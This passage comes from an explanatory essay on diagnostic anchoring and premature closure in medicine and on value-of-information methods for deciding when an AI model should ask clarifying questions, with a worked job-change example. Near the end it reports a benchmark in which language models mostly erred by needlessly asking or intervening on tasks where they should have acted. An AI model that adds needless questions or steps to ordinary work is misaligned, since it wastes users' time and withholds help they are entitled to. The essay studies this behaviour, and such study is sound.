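The argument depends on the last row. If the note had identified patients with a lower risk of clots, a smaller share of them should have turned out to have one. The rates were about the same, so the note seems to have given doctors no information about the risk. It should not have changed their testing, just as an answer about stress should not have changed the odds in the headache example. Yet doctors tested about a third fewer of these patients and found fewer of the embolisms on the day.

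The 30-day figures are too imprecise to show that the risks were identical. The margin of error runs from about a fifth fewer embolisms in the labelled group to a third more, and some clots may have formed after the visit. Before adjustment, only 0.05% of the 4,392 visits by patients with the label led to a diagnosis of embolism in the department, which is about two patients. The difference in testing is much more reliable because it is based on hundreds of patients.

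The main objection is that the two groups differed from the start. Walsh-Blackmore, who reviewed the study for the medical digest JournalFeed, points out that patients without the label more often had a fast heartbeat (21.2% against 13.7%) and recent cancer (16.0% against 12.8%), both of which raise suspicion of a clot. Patients with the label were more likely to have been in hospital for heart failure in the past year (43.6% against 25.5%). Nurses presumably had reasons for writing "heart failure", and those same reasons may have led doctors not to look further.

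Ly and colleagues adjusted for all of these differences and got similar results from a smaller, matched sample. They could not adjust for what the records left out, such as whether the patient was coughing up blood or whether the nurse knew him from earlier visits. They also couldn't rule out that the patient influenced both the nurse and the doctor. A man who tells the nurse "it's my heart again" will probably tell the doctor the same thing, and the doctor may never read the note. The doctor would then still be giving too much weight to an early suggestion, but it would have come from the patient. Ana's assistant would face the same situation, because Ana herself supplies the misleading label, "better-paid job".

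Ly and colleagues think anchoring probably accounts for only a small part of delayed diagnoses of embolism. They don't know whether the delays harmed anyone.

### Experiments that supply the wrong lead

Random assignment can control for differences that statistical adjustment can't. Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, randomly assigned 156 medical students to three versions of one emergency. The patient was a mannequin, voiced by a doctor in another room, with chest pain and breathlessness caused by a heart attack. In every version, the patient said his family doctor had sent him in urgently. The family doctor had called it an emergency in the first version, a heart attack in the second and a pulmonary embolism in the third. The rest of the script was the same.

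When the family doctor gave no diagnosis, 48 of 52 students (92%) recognised the heart attack. When the doctor gave the wrong diagnosis, only 14 of 52 (27%) did, and 31 answered embolism. Meyer and colleagues then tried two of the versions on 44 physicians. Of the 21 who heard no diagnosis, 20 were right, compared with 15 of the 23 who heard the wrong one. The researchers stopped the physicians' trial early because the difference was already clear, a practice that tends to exaggerate effects.

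A family doctor's opinion is evidence, so it should have raised the probability of an embolism. But the symptoms were clear enough for nearly everyone in the first group to diagnose the heart attack correctly, so most of the misled students adjusted too little from the doctor's suggestion. They had an extra minute to examine the patient but asked no more questions than the students who heard no diagnosis, with a median of seven in both groups. The misled physicians behaved more safely than their diagnoses suggest, since all but two either named the heart attack or ordered the ECG that would have revealed it.

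By Martínez and Martínez's standard, this trial can't separate anchoring from confirmation bias, because "embolism" is both an early piece of information and a hypothesis. The physicians' choice of tests suggests that both biases may have played a part. Those who heard the wrong diagnosis were more likely to order a blood test for clots and to examine the legs. Either check could have confirmed an embolism or counted against it.

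In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tried to observe premature closure directly. They gave 58 medical students 12 written cases, some containing a striking but irrelevant detail. In one case, a man with liver disease had undergone surgery for prostate cancer five years earlier, which might tempt a student to diagnose a return of the cancer. The detail came at the beginning, at the end or not at all, and a computer recorded how long the students spent on each page.

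| | No misleading detail | At the beginning | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (0 to 1) | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Errors that matched the detail (0 to 1) | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Reading time per word | 0.49 seconds | 0.44 seconds | 0.46 seconds |

Students read significantly faster only when the misleading detail came first, as they would if they had made up their minds and were skimming the rest. Al Essa and colleagues concede that the students may instead have been reading only to confirm their first idea. The instructions may also have exaggerated the effect, since they told students to work quickly and that first impressions are often correct.

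As the last column shows, a misleading detail at the end caused almost as many matching errors, even though the students had by then read everything else and had little left to skip. A vivid finding can therefore mislead people without any premature closure. Al Essa and colleagues argue that premature closure results from too much confidence in an early, biased hypothesis and is not a bias in its own right.

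### When the evidence turns midway

In ordinary practice, a doctor's first hypothesis is often sensible, but later findings count against it. Krupat, Wormwood and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding premature closure and reaching diagnostic accuracy*, used four difficult cases that followed this pattern. The first four rounds of information narrowed the set of likely diagnoses, and findings from the fifth round onwards contradicted them. The participants were 25 medical students, 25 doctors in their second year of specialist training and 25 senior physicians who taught medicine.

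The three groups did about equally well. Across all of them, more accurate participants kept more diagnoses on their lists, asked for more rounds of information, and were more willing to change their leading diagnosis when a finding contradicted it. The study's design partly explains the link between accuracy and changing one's mind, because anyone who stuck with the diagnosis suggested by the first four rounds was likely to be wrong. The link with longer lists is more informative, because it suggests that people who keep considering alternatives find it easier to use contradictory evidence. However, the study did not test whether making someone write a longer list would help.

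Eva, Link and colleagues (2010), in *Swapping Horses Midstream*, got a different result in a study of 256 practising physicians. Each watched a simulated patient who might have had coronary heart disease, gave a first impression halfway through and made a final diagnosis at the end. Less experienced physicians were more likely to change their minds. Neither the number of other diagnoses a physician considered nor their certainty at the midpoint made a difference.

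Switching diagnoses less often does not show that experience makes doctors stubborn, because switching is good only when the first diagnosis was wrong. Lin, a physician, notes in a summary that experienced and inexperienced doctors switched to heart disease from another diagnosis about equally often. The difference in switching must therefore have come mainly from other changes, such as abandoning heart disease, and if the patient did have heart disease, those changes were for the worse. Eva and colleagues measured whether physicians switched, while Krupat and colleagues also measured whether they were right.

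Doctors don't generally cling to their first idea either. In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (2022), physicians changed their initial diagnosis 48% of the time. The rate was similar with early suggestions of possible diagnoses (50%) and without them (47%). Physicians who were more certain at the start changed less often, contrary to what Eva and colleagues found.

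Krupat and colleagues' design would suit preference elicitation well. Ana could talk about salaries for four messages, then mention in the fifth that she would take less money to work for someone else. A tester could see whether the assistant adds her manager to its list of hypotheses, and whether it does so sooner if it has been considering several motives.

### Bias or missing knowledge

In *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues argue that diagnostic skill depends mainly on knowledge, and they dispute that bias is the root cause of error. If they are right, doctors who know more about the relevant diseases should make fewer of these mistakes, and warning doctors about bias should help little.

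Some of the evidence fits this explanation. In Meyer and colleagues' study, a wrong diagnosis from the family doctor lowered students' accuracy by 65 percentage points but physicians' by only 30. Al Essa and colleagues also favour this explanation. They report from their earlier work that misleading information has no effect on doctors who know enough about the diseases involved, especially the findings that distinguish diseases that look alike. Braun and colleagues studied students diagnosing breathlessness and attributed more errors to missing knowledge than to premature closure.

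Other results don't fit the explanation that doctors make these errors because they lack knowledge. Graber and colleagues seldom traced practising internists' errors to inadequate knowledge. The senior physicians in Krupat and colleagues' study certainly knew more than the students but did no better. All the new doctors Prakash and colleagues assessed knew how the four emergencies in the study usually appear, but the assessors still recorded premature closure in 79% of sessions.

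Meyer and colleagues' study shows how both sides could be partly right. Before the simulation, students listed the typical symptoms of a heart attack. Those who then asked the patient whether the pain spread to other parts of the body were more likely to reach the right diagnosis, but students who had listed spreading pain as a symptom were no more likely to ask about it. Testing what an elicitor knows is therefore a poor substitute for watching what it asks. An assistant might produce an excellent list of reasons why people leave their jobs but never ask Ana about her manager.

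### When stopping early is right

Doctors have to stop considering alternatives at some point, and they are often right to do so early. Prakash and colleagues recorded premature closure in 55 of 70 sessions, but the new doctors reached the correct diagnosis in 57, so at least 42 sessions involved both. If the assessors were right about the reasoning, a doctor can stop too soon and still be correct because the first idea was good.

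More testing can also harm patients. Only about 1% of the patients in Ly and colleagues' study received a diagnosis of embolism within a month. Scanning all of them would have exposed the other 99% to radiation, delay and the risk of false alarms. Whether a doctor stopped too soon depends on the remaining alternatives and the stakes, as it does for an assistant's early guess. The outcome doesn't settle the question, so the supervisors were wrong to mark down trainees for bad luck.

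Some evidence suggests that people who get a diagnosis wrong tend to have spent less time on the patient's history. *Reducing misdiagnoses and cognitive errors using virtual patients and automated feedback* (2026) analysed 12,400 computer-simulated cases completed by 1,066 medical students, who got a fifth of them wrong. The students spent an average of 9.0 minutes on the history in the cases they got right and 6.2 minutes in the cases they got wrong. Time spent on test results did not differ in this way. We can't tell from this study whether the extra minutes helped or whether better students simply take more interest in the history.

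The argument's third premise was that trained clinicians err in predictable ways. The randomised experiments support this premise about the direction of errors, since an early wrong lead makes people much more likely to give it as their final diagnosis. In Meyer and colleagues' experiment, 60% of students who heard the family doctor's wrong diagnosis gave it themselves, compared with 2% of those who hadn't heard it. This is enough to design a test, in which a tester plants a misleading lead and counts how many answers follow it. The evidence on frequency is much weaker. The studies that call these errors the most common causes of misdiagnosis relied on people who knew the outcome, and nobody knows how often the errors occur in everyday practice, so we can't say how much Ana should worry about them.

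### What has been tried

Teaching doctors about the biases so that they can catch themselves looks unpromising, given Zwaan and colleagues' results. If physicians can't agree on which biases are present in a written case that somebody else worked through, they will probably find it harder to spot their own while a patient is waiting.

Checklists cover either the subject matter, such as the features to check on a heart tracing, or the process of thinking, with prompts such as "what else can it be?" A brief from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) reports that subject-matter checklists have reduced errors in several studies, including studies of heart tracings, but that the effects are often small or limited to some groups of clinicians.

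Deliberate reflection has a better record. In the procedure described in *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, the doctor reads the case, gives a first diagnosis, and lists the findings that support it, the findings that count against it, and the expected findings that are missing. The doctor then does the same for each alternative diagnosis they can think of. *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making* (Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth, 2019) pooled the trials of guided reflection and found an average improvement of 0.38 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.23 to 0.52. An improvement of that size would move a doctor from the middle of a group to ahead of about 65% of it.

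It is less clear which part of the procedure improves diagnoses. In *Think Twice*, Mamede, Hautz and colleagues asked 167 physicians in Switzerland to diagnose eight hard cases quickly and then go back to each one. One group received no further instructions, while the other three wrote down evidence for their first diagnosis, evidence against it, or both. Average accuracy rose from 0.22 to 0.26, or about one more correct diagnosis per 25 cases, and the four groups did not differ significantly. Looking for contrary evidence, the standard advice against confirmation bias, did no better than looking for supporting evidence.

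The physicians spent just under two minutes on the second look. The full procedure takes five to seven minutes, and in earlier studies it raised accuracy on complex cases by 40% or more. Mamede and colleagues think the difference may come from the step they left out, in which the doctor must produce alternative diagnoses and examine each one. They also consider the full procedure too slow for real clinics.

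Listing alternative diagnoses doesn't always help. In an experiment by Ilgen and colleagues, which Mamede and colleagues describe, physicians who summarised the case and listed alternatives before committing to a diagnosis were no more accurate than physicians who gave the first plausible answer. Mamede and colleagues suggest that reflection helps when a doctor already has a diagnosis to check and can go back to the case, but does little when it amounts to being careful from the start. Reflection also requires enough knowledge to recognise the finding the doctor missed the first time.

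Cognitive reasoning tools improve diagnostic accuracy less when they have to be practical for everyday clinical work. In *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, Staal, Hooftman and Gunput (2022) combined 26 studies and found small improvements.

Another option is to change what the doctor sees first. Ly and colleagues suggest that triage notes could give the patient's symptoms instead of a diagnosis. Walsh-Blackmore disagrees, saying that the problem is how doctors respond to the information, not that nurses provide it. A note about heart failure can help a doctor decide which drugs are safe. The two views are compatible if the note separates the patient's words from anyone's interpretation of them. An assistant that stores notes between conversations could likewise record that Ana asked for a better-paid job and, on a separate line, that money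 is one possible reason.

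## Choosing the next question and deciding when to stop

A doctor who considers other diagnoses still has to choose the next question and decide when to stop. Decision theorists use one rule for both: a question is worth asking only if the expected improvement in the final decision outweighs the burden of asking. They call that expected improvement the question's value of information.

The notation here follows Dong, Hu and colleagues' *Value of Information* (2026). Let *b(h)* be the probability that the elicitor gives to hypothesis *h*, and let *U(h, a)* be how good action *a* would be if *h* were true. An elicitor that acts now should take the action with the highest expected utility, so its position is worth

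$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_h b(h)\,U(h,a)$$

If the elicitor instead asks question *q* and hears answer *y*, it uses Bayes' rule to update *b* to new beliefs, *b<sub>y</sub>*. It can't know the answer in advance, so it averages over the possible answers and subtracts what it could get by acting now:

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

If every question reduces utility by *c*, the elicitor asks the question with the highest value of information if that value exceeds *c*. Otherwise, it stops asking and acts.

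### Ana's case in numbers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant sees a 60% chance that Ana wants money, a 30% chance that she wants recognition and a 10% chance that she wants to get away from her manager. The matching plans are, respectively, applying elsewhere, seeking a promotion and arranging a transfer. The plan that matches what she wants is worth 10 to her, and any other plan is worth 0. Each question subtracts 0.5 from the total.

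The assistant can ask whether she would stay if her employer matched the salary.

| Want | Probability before | Chance of "yes" | Probability after "yes" | Probability after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| Recognition | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| Distance from her manager | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

If the assistant acts at once, it assumes she wants money and can expect 0.6 × 10 = 6. If it asks, it hears "yes" 64% of the time and chooses money, which is then worth 8.44. It hears "no" 36% of the time and switches to recognition, worth 5.83. The average is 0.64 × 8.44 + 0.36 × 5.83 = 7.5, so the answer adds 1.5. Subtracting 0.5 for asking the question leaves 7.0, which is 1.0 more than acting at once.

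All of that gain comes from the "no". A "yes" makes the assistant more confident but doesn't change the plan.

### Why the most informative question may be useless

A common alternative is to ask whatever reduces uncertainty the most. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The expected information gain of a question is the average fall in entropy:

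$$H(b) = -\sum_h b(h)\log_2 b(h)$$

$$\text{EIG}(q) = H(b) - \sum_y P(y \mid q)\,H(b_y)$$

The salary question lowers the assistant's uncertainty from 1.30 bits to an average of 0.95, a gain of 0.35. Suppose the assistant could also ask whether Ana would put extra pay towards a house or a pension. It assigns the two equal probability, independent of her reasons for wanting a new job. Her answer would remove that uncertainty, a gain of one bit, which is nearly three times the gain from the salary question. But the answer would not change what the assistant should do, so the question has no value, and asking it still carries a penalty of 0.5.

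A useful answer can increase uncertainty. Ana's "no" to the salary question is the answer that improves the plan, but it raises entropy from 1.30 to 1.38 bits because the assistant no longer has a clear favourite.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compared value of information with information gain within one system. Language models had to answer ambiguous factual questions and could first ask a simulated user what the question meant. With a small model, the version using value of information reached its best score, 0.55 out of 1, after an average of 5.6 clarifying questions. The version using information gain asked up to nine and never scored above 0.54. With a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, methods that only reduced uncertainty scored about as well as value of information but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as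 many questions. The differences in score are tiny, so value of information mainly saves the user's time.

People also consider how much harm a mistake would do, though only roughly. In *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), 118 participants rated how likely they were to ask for clarification of an instruction. Some of the possible mistakes were harmless, such as opening the wrong kitchen cabinet, and others were harmful, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. People were much more likely to ask when the instruction was ambiguous, but three possible meanings had no more effect than two. The risk of a harmful mistake also made them more likely to ask, but less so than ambiguity did.

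### Three failures that look alike

An assistant could choose the wrong plan for Ana because of premature closure, anchoring or an incomplete hypothesis set. The calculation separates them.

Premature closure means acting while some available question is worth more than it costs. If the assistant acts on money without asking, it expects 6.0 and forgoes the extra 1.0. But acting early is not always premature. If the assistant had started out 80% sure about money, with recognition still three times as likely as the manager, a "no" would still change its plan. The question would be worth only 0.25, though, which is less than it costs, so the assistant should act at once. Above 84%, money would remain the most likely option even after a "no".

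Anchoring wastes a question that the assistant did ask. The earlier formula for anchoring raised the likelihood ratio to a power *w*, which has the same effect as raising each likelihood to that power. With *w* = 0.25, a "no" lowers the probability of money only from 0.60 to 0.48 and raises that of recognition to 0.39. The assistant still chooses money whatever Ana replies, so it expects 6 minus the 0.5 for asking, or 5.5, when it could have expected 6 without asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove more generally that information has no value to a decision-maker whose actions don't depend on it.

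Milder anchoring can be harmless. At *w* = 0.5 the assistant would change its beliefs too slowly, but it would still switch to recognition after a "no" and so would lose nothing here. The plan goes wrong only when *w* falls below about 0.36. A test of anchoring should therefore record both the elicitor's probabilities and its decisions, since the probabilities can be wrong without affecting the decisions.

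An incomplete hypothesis set is harder to spot. Suppose the assistant's hypotheses leave out the manager, and it assigns a probability of two-thirds to money and one-third to recognition. Like the assistant with the complete set, it asks the salary question and switches to recognition after a "no", so its average result is also 7.0.

The two assistants first differ after a "no", when the complete one could ask Ana whether she would still want to leave if she reported to someone else. Say the chance of "yes" is 90% if she wants money or recognition, and 10% if her manager is the problem. The answer would raise the expected result from 5.83 to 7.5, easily enough to justify asking. The incomplete assistant never asks, because it considers only money and recognition, and "yes" is equally likely with either.

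It wouldn't help if Ana volunteered the answer either, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero. If her manager is the problem, the incomplete assistant fails every time, while the complete one finds the right plan 81% of the time. But averaged over all three wants, the complete assistant scores only about 0.4 more, so average scores barely show the problem. The only warning would be an answer that was unlikely under every hypothesis on the list. The assistant should then look for new hypotheses, which Bayes' rule won't supply.

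### Testing and treatment thresholds

Pauker and Kassirer gave doctors a similar rule in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). It starts from a doctor who must decide whether to treat and has no further tests to order. Let *B* be the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and *H* the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. As Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues explain in *The threshold model revisited* (2018), the doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above

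$$P_t = \frac{1}{1 + B/H}$$

If the benefit is four times the harm, the treatment threshold is 20%.

A test splits this threshold in two. Sensitivity (*Se*) is the share of diseased patients who test positive, and specificity (*Sp*) is the share of healthy patients who test negative. Leaving aside any cost or harm from the test itself, de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, give formulas equivalent to these:

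$$P_{\text{test}} = \frac{(1-Sp)\,H}{(1-Sp)\,H + Se\,B}$$

$$P_{\text{test-treat}} = \frac{Sp\,H}{Sp\,H + (1-Se)\,B}$$

If the test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, the thresholds in the example are about 5% and 67%. Below 5%, even a positive result leaves the probability of disease under 20%, so the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above 67%, even a negative result leaves it over 20%, so the doctor should treat without testing. The test can change the decision only between these thresholds, and the range in which it is worth doing is narrower if it is expensive or dangerous. The burden of a question narrows the range for Ana's assistant in the same way. A "no" could change its plan until it is 84% sure about money, but asking is worthwhile only until it is 76% sure.

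Doctors' own thresholds often differ greatly from the calculated ones. For tuberculosis, de Rooij and colleagues report calculated treatment thresholds of around 2–3%, yet most physicians said they wouldn't treat a patient whose probability of disease was below 20–50%. One explanation is that doctors are more bothered by harm they cause by treating than by harm they allow by not treating.

Djulbegovic and colleagues note that the original model did not explicitly include the decision-maker's values, so they add a weight for how much the patient minds the harms of treatment. In the example, if the treatment harms everyone equally, a patient who minds these harms twice as much has a treatment threshold of 40% instead of 20%. The right time to stop testing therefore depends partly on what the patient wants, which the doctor may not know.

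The formulas also treat every result as either positive or negative. Mungan argues in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that this leads to too little testing when the test gives a range of values. Replies in conversation also come in degrees. "I might stay, if some things changed" is more useful than a plain "no", and an assistant that expects only "yes" or "no" will undervalue the question.

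### Asking about utilities

Value of information can also shorten the long interviews that measuring utilities normally requires. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, applied it to prenatal testing. Their program starts from the spread of utilities among earlier patients, then repeats these steps:

1. Find the best plan given the current beliefs about this woman's utilities.
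2. Estimate the expected utility loss of that plan.
3. Stop if the expected loss is below a set limit.
4. Otherwise, ask the question with the highest value of information and update the beliefs.

The program asks the woman the usual questions, each a choice between a certain outcome and a lottery. After a single choice, it can ask about a different outcome instead of adjusting the odds until she has no preference, because a rough estimate of a utility is often enough to choose a plan.

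Chajewska and colleagues tested the program on the recorded utilities of 51 pregnant women. The model had 108 outcomes, but with the looser of two stopping limits the program needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age. The average loss was 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the worst single loss was 0.28. The stricter limit took 5.9 to 9.0 questions and cut the worst loss to 0.087. The questions also tended to be easy, far from the point where a woman would find it hard to choose. The program took its answers from the recorded utilities, so the test did not account for fatigue or inconsistent replies.

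This method considers only one question ahead, and Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, shows how that can fail. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a model of step-by-step choice when part of the situation is hidden. Here the hidden part is the person's utility function. At each step the system can ask a question, which costs something and may get a mistaken answer, or make a final decision. Leaving out a discount for delay, the value of a set of beliefs is

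$$V^*(b) = \max\Big\{V(b),\; \max_q \Big[\sum_y P(y \mid q)\,V^*(b_y) - c(q)\Big]\Big\}$$

Unlike the one-step rule, this equation has *V\** on both sides, so the value of a question includes the value of the questions that may follow it.

In Boutilier's example, six outcomes form a ring. The person values two neighbouring outcomes at about 0.95 each and the other four at about 0.05, but the system starts with no information about which pair it is. The system can choose a gamble on any pair, which produces one of those two outcomes at random, or a safe option worth about 0.75. Suppose an answer shows that the person likes outcome 1. The pair could still be 1 and 2 or 6 and 1, so the best gamble has an expected value of 0.725, less than the safe option. No single answer can change the decision, so a system that looks only one question ahead asks nothing. Two answers could identify the pair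 and raise the result to about 0.95.

Ana's case has a milder version of this problem. The question about reporting to someone else is worth only 0.3 as an opening question, too little to justify asking it, but 1.67 after a "no" about salary. The one-step rule still leads to it because the salary question is worth asking on its own. However, the rule's estimate for the whole conversation is 7.0, below the true value of 7.4.

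Looking further ahead takes a lot of computation, so Boutilier had to approximate the values. His early program often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

### When nobody knows the priors

All of these methods need probabilities to start from. An elicitor without them can use minimax regret instead. Regret is another name for utility loss. The elicitor considers every hypothesis that the answers so far allow, finds the largest possible regret of each action, and picks the action for which this is smallest:

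$$\min_a \max_{h \in F} \Big[\max_{a'} U(h,a') - U(h,a)\Big]$$

Here *F* is the set of hypotheses still allowed. Wang and Boutilier compared ways of choosing questions to reduce this worst-case loss as quickly as possible. In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues applied the idea to products with many possible configurations.

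For Ana, each of the three plans has a maximum regret of 10, because each could be completely wrong. Suppose she could also take a compromise job with slightly better pay, a slightly better title and a different boss, worth 5 to her whatever she wants. Its maximum regret is 5, so an elicitor using minimax regret would choose it, while one maximising expected utility would choose the money plan, which has an expected utility of 6. The compromise protects Ana if she wants something unusual, but gives her less if she wants more money, as is common. The salary question wouldn't help an elicitor using minimax regret, because neither answer rules out a hypothesis for certain. The protection covers only the hypotheses in *F*, so the elicitor still has to think of the manager as a possibility.

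### What the calculation leaves out

Treating every question as equally burdensome is a simplification. A tenth question is usually more annoying than a first, and a question about Ana's manager may feel more intrusive than one about her commute. Chajewska and colleagues point out that some questions are also harder than others, and that the calculation can assign those a higher burden. But somebody has to measure that burden, and Dong and colleagues call modelling it accurately a major open problem.

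An assistant can also learn what someone wants by acting and seeing how they respond. If it sends Ana a list of vacancies and she replies that none of them would get her away from her boss, it has learned what it might otherwise have had to ask. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let simulated users correct an answer, their system relied more on corrections and asked fewer questions. With the small model, it needed about 3.6 questions and corrections per conversation, while the most accurate information-gain version needed 6.9 for almost the same score. Acting first only makes sense when a wrong action is easy to undo.

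The likelihoods are the weakest part of Ana's example because nobody has measured how often people who want recognition would stay for a matched salary. If the true figure were 65% instead of 30%, the question would no longer be worth asking. Language models can supply estimates, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues warn that the probabilities a model assigns to text often depend on irrelevant features such as typos and length.

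Bad estimates may explain a failure in Dong and colleagues' results. They tested their method on a guessing game that mixed animals, worth 1 point, with diseases, worth 10. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, the method beat all the hand-tuned alternatives when the penalty per question was 0.05 or less. At a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while asking nothing scored 0. A correct calculation would rule out any question expected to lower the score. The models' probabilities were also less reliable for diseases than for animals.

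The models also assume that asking a question doesn't change its answer. Boutilier's hidden utility function stays the same throughout the conversation. Yet Chajewska and colleagues cite research in which the utilities people gave depended on the order of the questions. If the salary question makes Ana think more about money, her "yes" is partly a result of being asked, but a Bayesian update will count it as evidence of what she wanted all along.

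### Do language models know when to ask?

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can tell when a gap in what they know about people's preferences affects the decision. A model should act if some option is acceptable under every preference the people might have. It should ask if each possible preference allows a solution but no single option satisfies every one. If no option meets the requirements, it should propose relaxing one requirement, using the smallest permitted change.

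In one example, four residents rank four apartments, and the rule is to pick the one whose worst ranking is best.

| | Apartment 1 | Apartment 2 | Apartment 3 | Apartment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident 1 | 3rd | 4th | 2nd | 1st |
| Resident 2 | 3rd | 2nd | 4th | 1st |
| Resident 3 | 1st | 3rd | 2nd | 4th |
| Resident 4 | 3rd | 1st | 4th | 2nd |
| Worst ranking | 3rd | 4th | 4th | 4th |

Apartment 1 wins. Suppose it is unknown whether Resident 1 prefers apartment 3 to apartment 1. Swapping the two in Resident 1's ranking leaves apartment 1 the winner, so the model should act without asking. If the unknown preference is between apartments 1 and 2, swapping them makes apartment 2 the winner, so the model should ask. Both cases lack one comparison, but learning it has value of information only in the second. In a third version, the rent limit is 7,000 and the commute limit is 18 minutes,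 and no apartment meets both. Asking about preferences can't help, but raising the rent limit to 10,000 would make apartment 3 possible.

Each model received 4,320 such tasks in pairs. Both tasks in a pair had the same kind of gap or constraint, but only one required the model to ask a question or relax a constraint.

| Model | Correct decisions | Pairs with both decisions correct |
|---|---|---|
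| GPT-6-Astra | 92.6% | 85.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 91.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude-5-Sonnet | 87.2% | 76.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.5% | 70.4% |

Most mistakes by the leading models were needless interventions, made on tasks where the model should have acted. These accounted for 303 of GPT-6-Astra's 321 errors and 468 of Claude-5-Sonnet's 551. Gemini-3.1-Pro intervened needlessly 244 times and failed 119 times to intervene when it should have.

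The wording of the tasks caused part of the problem. On a subset of the tasks, specifying exactly what an answer must contain raised GPT-6-Astra's score for pairs from 85.7% to 89.2%. Also requiring evidence, such as the best option under each possible preference, raised it to 95.2%. That evidence shows whether one option suits every case, so the model may have needed a prompt to make the comparison.

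Li and colleagues' standard is stricter than a value-of-information test because it doesn't account for probabilities or the burden of asking. No plan suits all three things Ana might want, so their rule would require a question even if the assistant were 95% sure that she wanted money.

The needless questions in these results count against the simple claim that language models always commit too early. But the tasks stated the missing comparison and gave the models everything they needed to list the possibilities. Ana's request has no visible gap, and the assistant would have to think of her manager unprompted. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' experiments, the models had to work out the possible meanings themselves, and reasoning models given no explicit method for valuing questions asked very few.

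## When doctors misjudge what patients want

In the medical examples so far, the hidden state has been a disease, but doctors also have to diagnose a preference: what the patient would want done about the disease. Mulley and colleagues give the example of Susan, a 78-year-old with heart failure who learns that she also has breast cancer. She dreads surgery, but her surgeon insists and she has a mastectomy. The pathologist confirms the cancer. Later she talks to a friend of the same age who turned down surgery and took hormone therapy to slow the tumour, reckoning that something else would probably kill her first. Susan realises that she would have done the same if she had known about that option.

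To show that such mistakes are common, Mulley and colleagues compare what doctors and breast cancer patients regard as the patients' priorities.

| Goal | Doctors | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the breast | 71% | 7% |
| Living as long as possible, when considering chemotherapy | 96% | 59% |
| Avoiding a prosthesis, when considering reconstruction | 0% | 35% |

The figures come from Lee and colleagues' *Development of instruments to measure the quality of breast cancer treatment decisions* (2010), which set out to identify the facts and goals that matter in each decision. Mulley and colleagues present the first two figures for doctors as estimates of how many patients hold each goal. But the zero counts the doctors who said that avoiding a prosthesis was important to patients. If the other two figures also count doctors, they show what doctors think a typical patient wants. Either way,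 the gaps concern patients in general, so a doctor who misjudges the average patient could still learn what each woman wants by asking her.

Patients also change their minds once somebody explains the options. In a Toronto trial of patients with stable angina (predictable chest pain on exertion), information about the treatments reduced the share who wanted surgery or an artery-opening procedure from 75% to 58%. In a study of back pain, information lowered the share choosing surgery from 47% to 32% among patients with a slipped disc, which usually gets better without an operation, but raised it from 29% to 39% among patients with a narrowed spinal canal, which usually doesn't. The evidence on prostate surgery is less consistent. One observational study found that 40% fewer men wanted the operation once they knew it could harm their sex lives. Of two small later trials, one found a similar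 fall and the other a rise.

Most of the angina patients had mistakenly believed that opening an artery would make a heart attack less likely. They probably wanted to avoid a heart attack both before and after learning otherwise. Mulley and colleagues would say that the patients' outcome preference stayed the same while their treatment preference changed. An elicitor can therefore record a request perfectly and still misdiagnose the preference behind it, because the request also depends on the person's beliefs. Ana, for example, may be asking for a job elsewhere only because she thinks her employer never allows transfers.

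### Why nobody notices

Doctors can misjudge what a patient wants and never find out, whereas a missed disease usually gets worse and brings the patient back. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* compares two patients who have the same operation. Susan recovered, and the laboratory confirmed that she'd had cancer, so her surgeon had every reason to count the case as a success. She later learned by chance that there had been an alternative, but she saw no point in bringing it up because she couldn't undo the surgery. Linda has the operation because of a mix-up over her biopsy. When the error comes to light, the hospital opens an inquiry and Linda considers suing.

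These errors are easier to see across a whole population. In 2010, the rate at which patients with stable angina had their arteries opened varied nearly tenfold across 152 areas of England. Mulley and colleagues attribute such variation partly to doctors' uncertainty about what patients want and partly to uncertainty about what the treatments do. But you can't tell from these rates which patients had the wrong treatment, and individual doctors learn nothing from them. Mulley and colleagues therefore want the health service to measure how accurately doctors diagnose preferences and to publish the results.

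Ana's assistant would have the same trouble. Ana might well thank it for a raise, give it a good rating and later blame herself for not being happier.

### Explaining first, then asking

Mulley and colleagues think it is too early to ask patients what they want when they first arrive, because a preference stated then is only an opinion based on what the patient knows at that moment. In their procedure, doctors first guard against their own bias. They should avoid asking themselves what they would do, or what they would advise their spouse to do, since the patient may weigh the risks differently. They should also be wary of favouring the treatment they specialise in. The doctor then forms a provisional idea of what the patient wants and has three kinds of conversation.

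1. In "team talk", the doctor explains that there is more than one reasonable treatment and that the best choice depends on what matters most to the patient.
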